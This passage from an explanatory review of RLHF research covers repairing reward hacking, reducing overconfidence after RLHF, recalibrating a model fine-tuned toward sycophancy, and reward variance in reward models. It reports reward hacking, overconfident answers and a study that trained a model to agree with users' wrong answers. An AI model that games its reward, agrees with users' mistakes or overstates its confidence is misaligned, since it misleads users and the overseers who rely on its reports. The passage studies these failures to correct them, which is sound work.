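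The imitation method achieved about 80% of the largest reduction in the gap with half the compute. The simpler methods in the table did not use the labelled examples of reward hacking, so the comparison is somewhat uneven. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that collecting such examples requires some idea of what the hacking looks like, which limits the method's use against a bias that nobody has noticed. The method also repairs a policy only after the developer has paid for the faulty training run.

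### Overconfident answers: retraining against adjusting the scores

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested both approaches on the same problem, overconfidence. They asked language models to rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 10, and found that models gave higher ratings after RLHF than before. Reward models seemed to be a cause, because when the same answer was paired with a high rating and a low one, they tended to favour the high one, even for answers that people had rejected.

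The first remedy, PPO-M, fine-tunes the reward model on existing preference pairs, so it needs no new human labels. Random high and low confidence ratings are attached to both responses in each pair. The reward model learns to score the preferred response higher when its rating is high, and the rejected response higher when its rating is low.

The second, PPO-C, leaves the reward model as it is and adjusts the scores during training. It removes the rating from the response, scores the remaining text and computes

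adjusted score = r + 2 × (r − running average) × (c − 0.5),

where r is the score of the text, the running average covers recent scores, and c is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the running average is 1. An answer that scores 2 gets 2.8 if the policy states 90% confidence and 1.4 if it states 20%. For an answer that scores 0, the adjusted scores are −0.8 and 0.6.

The table shows results for Llama 3 8B when it answered without writing out its reasoning. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence.

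| Test | Accuracy: ordinary PPO / PPO-M / PPO-C | Calibration error: ordinary PPO / PPO-M / PPO-C |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 11.0% / 11.9% / 10.5% | 0.88 / 0.84 / 0.80 |
| SciQ (science) | 91.1% / 89.8% / 90.6% | 0.07 / 0.03 / 0.03 |
| CommonsenseQA | 76.4% / 77.1% / 77.0% | 0.17 / 0.12 / 0.05 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 46.5% / 47.0% / 44.6% | 0.43 / 0.40 / 0.35 |
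| Object counting | 49.1% / 50.5% / 50.9% | 0.51 / 0.48 / 0.44 |
| Professional knowledge | 50.5% / 50.2% / 48.0% | 0.41 / 0.38 / 0.33 |

Adjusting the scores gave lower calibration error than retraining on five of the six tests, while retraining gave slightly higher accuracy on average. With a second base model, Mistral 7B, the retrained reward model instead had the lower calibration error on five of six. Neither method is clearly better on this evidence.

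PPO-M and PPO-C mostly lowered the stated confidence and did little to help it separate right answers from wrong ones. Averaged over the six tests for Llama 3, the chance that a random right answer came with higher confidence than a random wrong one was 0.55 with ordinary PPO, 0.56 with PPO-M and 0.54 with PPO-C. Guessing would give 0.50. The models also remained badly overconfident on hard questions. On GSM8K, the policy trained with PPO-C was right about 10% of the time but stated an average confidence of about 90%.

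PPO-C's adjustment could not have produced exact calibration anyway, because it is linear in the stated confidence. The adjusted score is highest at 100% confidence for any answer whose text scores above the running average, and at 0% for any answer below it. Under a proper scoring rule, a model would get its highest expected score by stating its honest probability. The running average also mixes prompts, so the arbitrary constant in a prompt's scores can determine whether its answers land above or below the average. PPO-M has a similar limit, because its comparisons teach only that one response should have high confidence and the other low confidence.

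When Leng and colleagues strengthened the adjustment in PPO-C by raising its multiplier from 0.5 to 2, calibration error on CommonsenseQA fell from 0.16 to 0.05, but the score on Arena-Hard, a test of difficult user requests, also fell, from 14.7 to 13.7. Combining the two methods gave an average calibration error of 0.44, worse than either alone and slightly worse than ordinary PPO. PPO-C removes the rating before the reward model reads the answer, so the combination doesn't use what the reward model has learned about ratings. This explains why combining the methods brought no extra gain, but not why it made calibration worse.

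Leng and colleagues also trained the policy directly by adding the confidence comparisons to direct preference optimisation. For Mistral 7B, calibration error on CommonsenseQA fell from 0.18 to 0.05. Training on the same response pairs without confidence ratings lowered the error to 0.12, so more than a third of the improvement came from the extra training data. On SciQ, the added ratings made calibration worse.

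### Scaling a policy's confidence after training

A developer can also leave a trained policy unchanged and recalibrate the probabilities it gives to possible answers. Sahoo (2026) tried this in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, after rewarding Qwen3 8B for agreeing with wrong answers that a user suggested. The reward was 1 for agreeing, −1 for contradicting the user and 0.2 for anything else, plus a bonus for words such as "definitely". Sahoo then tested the model on 1,000 multiple-choice questions and measured its confidence as the probability it gave to the option it chose.

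Despite the paper's title, calibration error rose only from 0.097 to 0.103 after training, a difference that could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.38). The training may have been too weak to have much effect. Before training, the model corrected the user's wrong answer in two of three sample conversations, and Sahoo expects longer or more direct training to do more damage.

Scaling the probabilities afterwards did help. Sahoo fitted a rule with 20 parameters to 200 of the questions and tested it on the other 800. Calibration error fell from 0.107 to 0.042 for the model trained to agree, and from 0.101 to 0.060 for the original. The rule computes each option's new probability from the old probabilities of all four, so it can also change which option is most probable. It raised the accuracy of the model trained to agree from 54.3% to 57.3%.

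Sahoo argues that scaling could not fully undo the damage, because a third model, fine-tuned on correct answers, reached an error of 0.037. But the original model, which never had the harmful training, kept a larger error than either fine-tuned model. The error of the model trained to agree also varied between 0.042 and 0.066 as Sahoo changed the number of fitting questions from 100 to 500, so the 0.005 gap between the fine-tuned models means little. More importantly, scaling only adjusts the probabilities of a frozen model. If training had made the model agree with users' mistakes in conversation, correcting its multiple-choice probabilities would not have stopped it.

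### When a more accurate reward model trains a policy more slowly

A retrained reward model's accuracy, meaning how often it agrees with people's choices, can be a misleading measure of its quality. ODIN's reward model was slightly less accurate than the ordinary one but trained better policies, because it made different mistakes. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that accuracy can also mislead for a reason unrelated to biases.

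Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but reinforcement learning also depends on the gaps between them. Razin and colleagues define reward variance as the variance of the scores across the current policy's responses to a prompt. In their first theorem, they prove that training is slow if this variance is low at the start, however accurate the reward model is. The time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least a constant divided by the cube root of the variance, so a variance 1,000 times smaller makes this minimum time ten times longer. The theorem holds for the true reward as well as the learned one.

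Suppose a policy gives four responses to a prompt, each a quarter of the time.

| Response | True reward | Reward model 1 | Reward model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.03 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.0 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.2 |

The first reward model orders all six pairs correctly. The second gets only three right, because it reverses the order of B, C and D. But the policy's first update raises a response's probability in proportion to its lead over the average score. Response A leads by 0.015 under the first model and by 0.675 under the second, so the less accurate model pushes the policy towards the best response 45 times as hard.

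The second theorem shows that, for any starting policy, training with some perfectly accurate reward model raises the true reward arbitrarily more slowly than training with another that orders almost every pair of responses wrongly. The proof assumes a simplified policy that can adjust the probability of each response separately, and exact updates rather than estimates from samples.

In the example, retraining is unnecessary, because multiplying the first model's scores by 45 gives response A the same push. Razin and colleagues allow for this by putting reward models on a common scale in their experiments. Using a common scale across a broad dataset would not help much if a reward model spreads its scores widely over responses the policy never writes and gives nearly equal scores to those it does write. Dividing by the standard deviation for each prompt, as GRPO does, would widen those small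 gaps, but it would also increase any errors in them by the same factor.

Experiments with language models of up to 8 billion parameters supported the theory. In some cases, training on a learned reward model gave better results than training on the true reward, because the learned reward had higher variance. With unlimited training and no KL penalty, no other reward could give better results than the true one, so this advantage must come from faster progress.

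Reward variance also depends on the policy. Razin and colleagues prove that a reward model that works well for one language model can train another slowly, because the two write different responses. A developer who retrains a reward model should therefore test it on responses from the policy it will train, and check how widely the scores vary as well as how they rank the responses.
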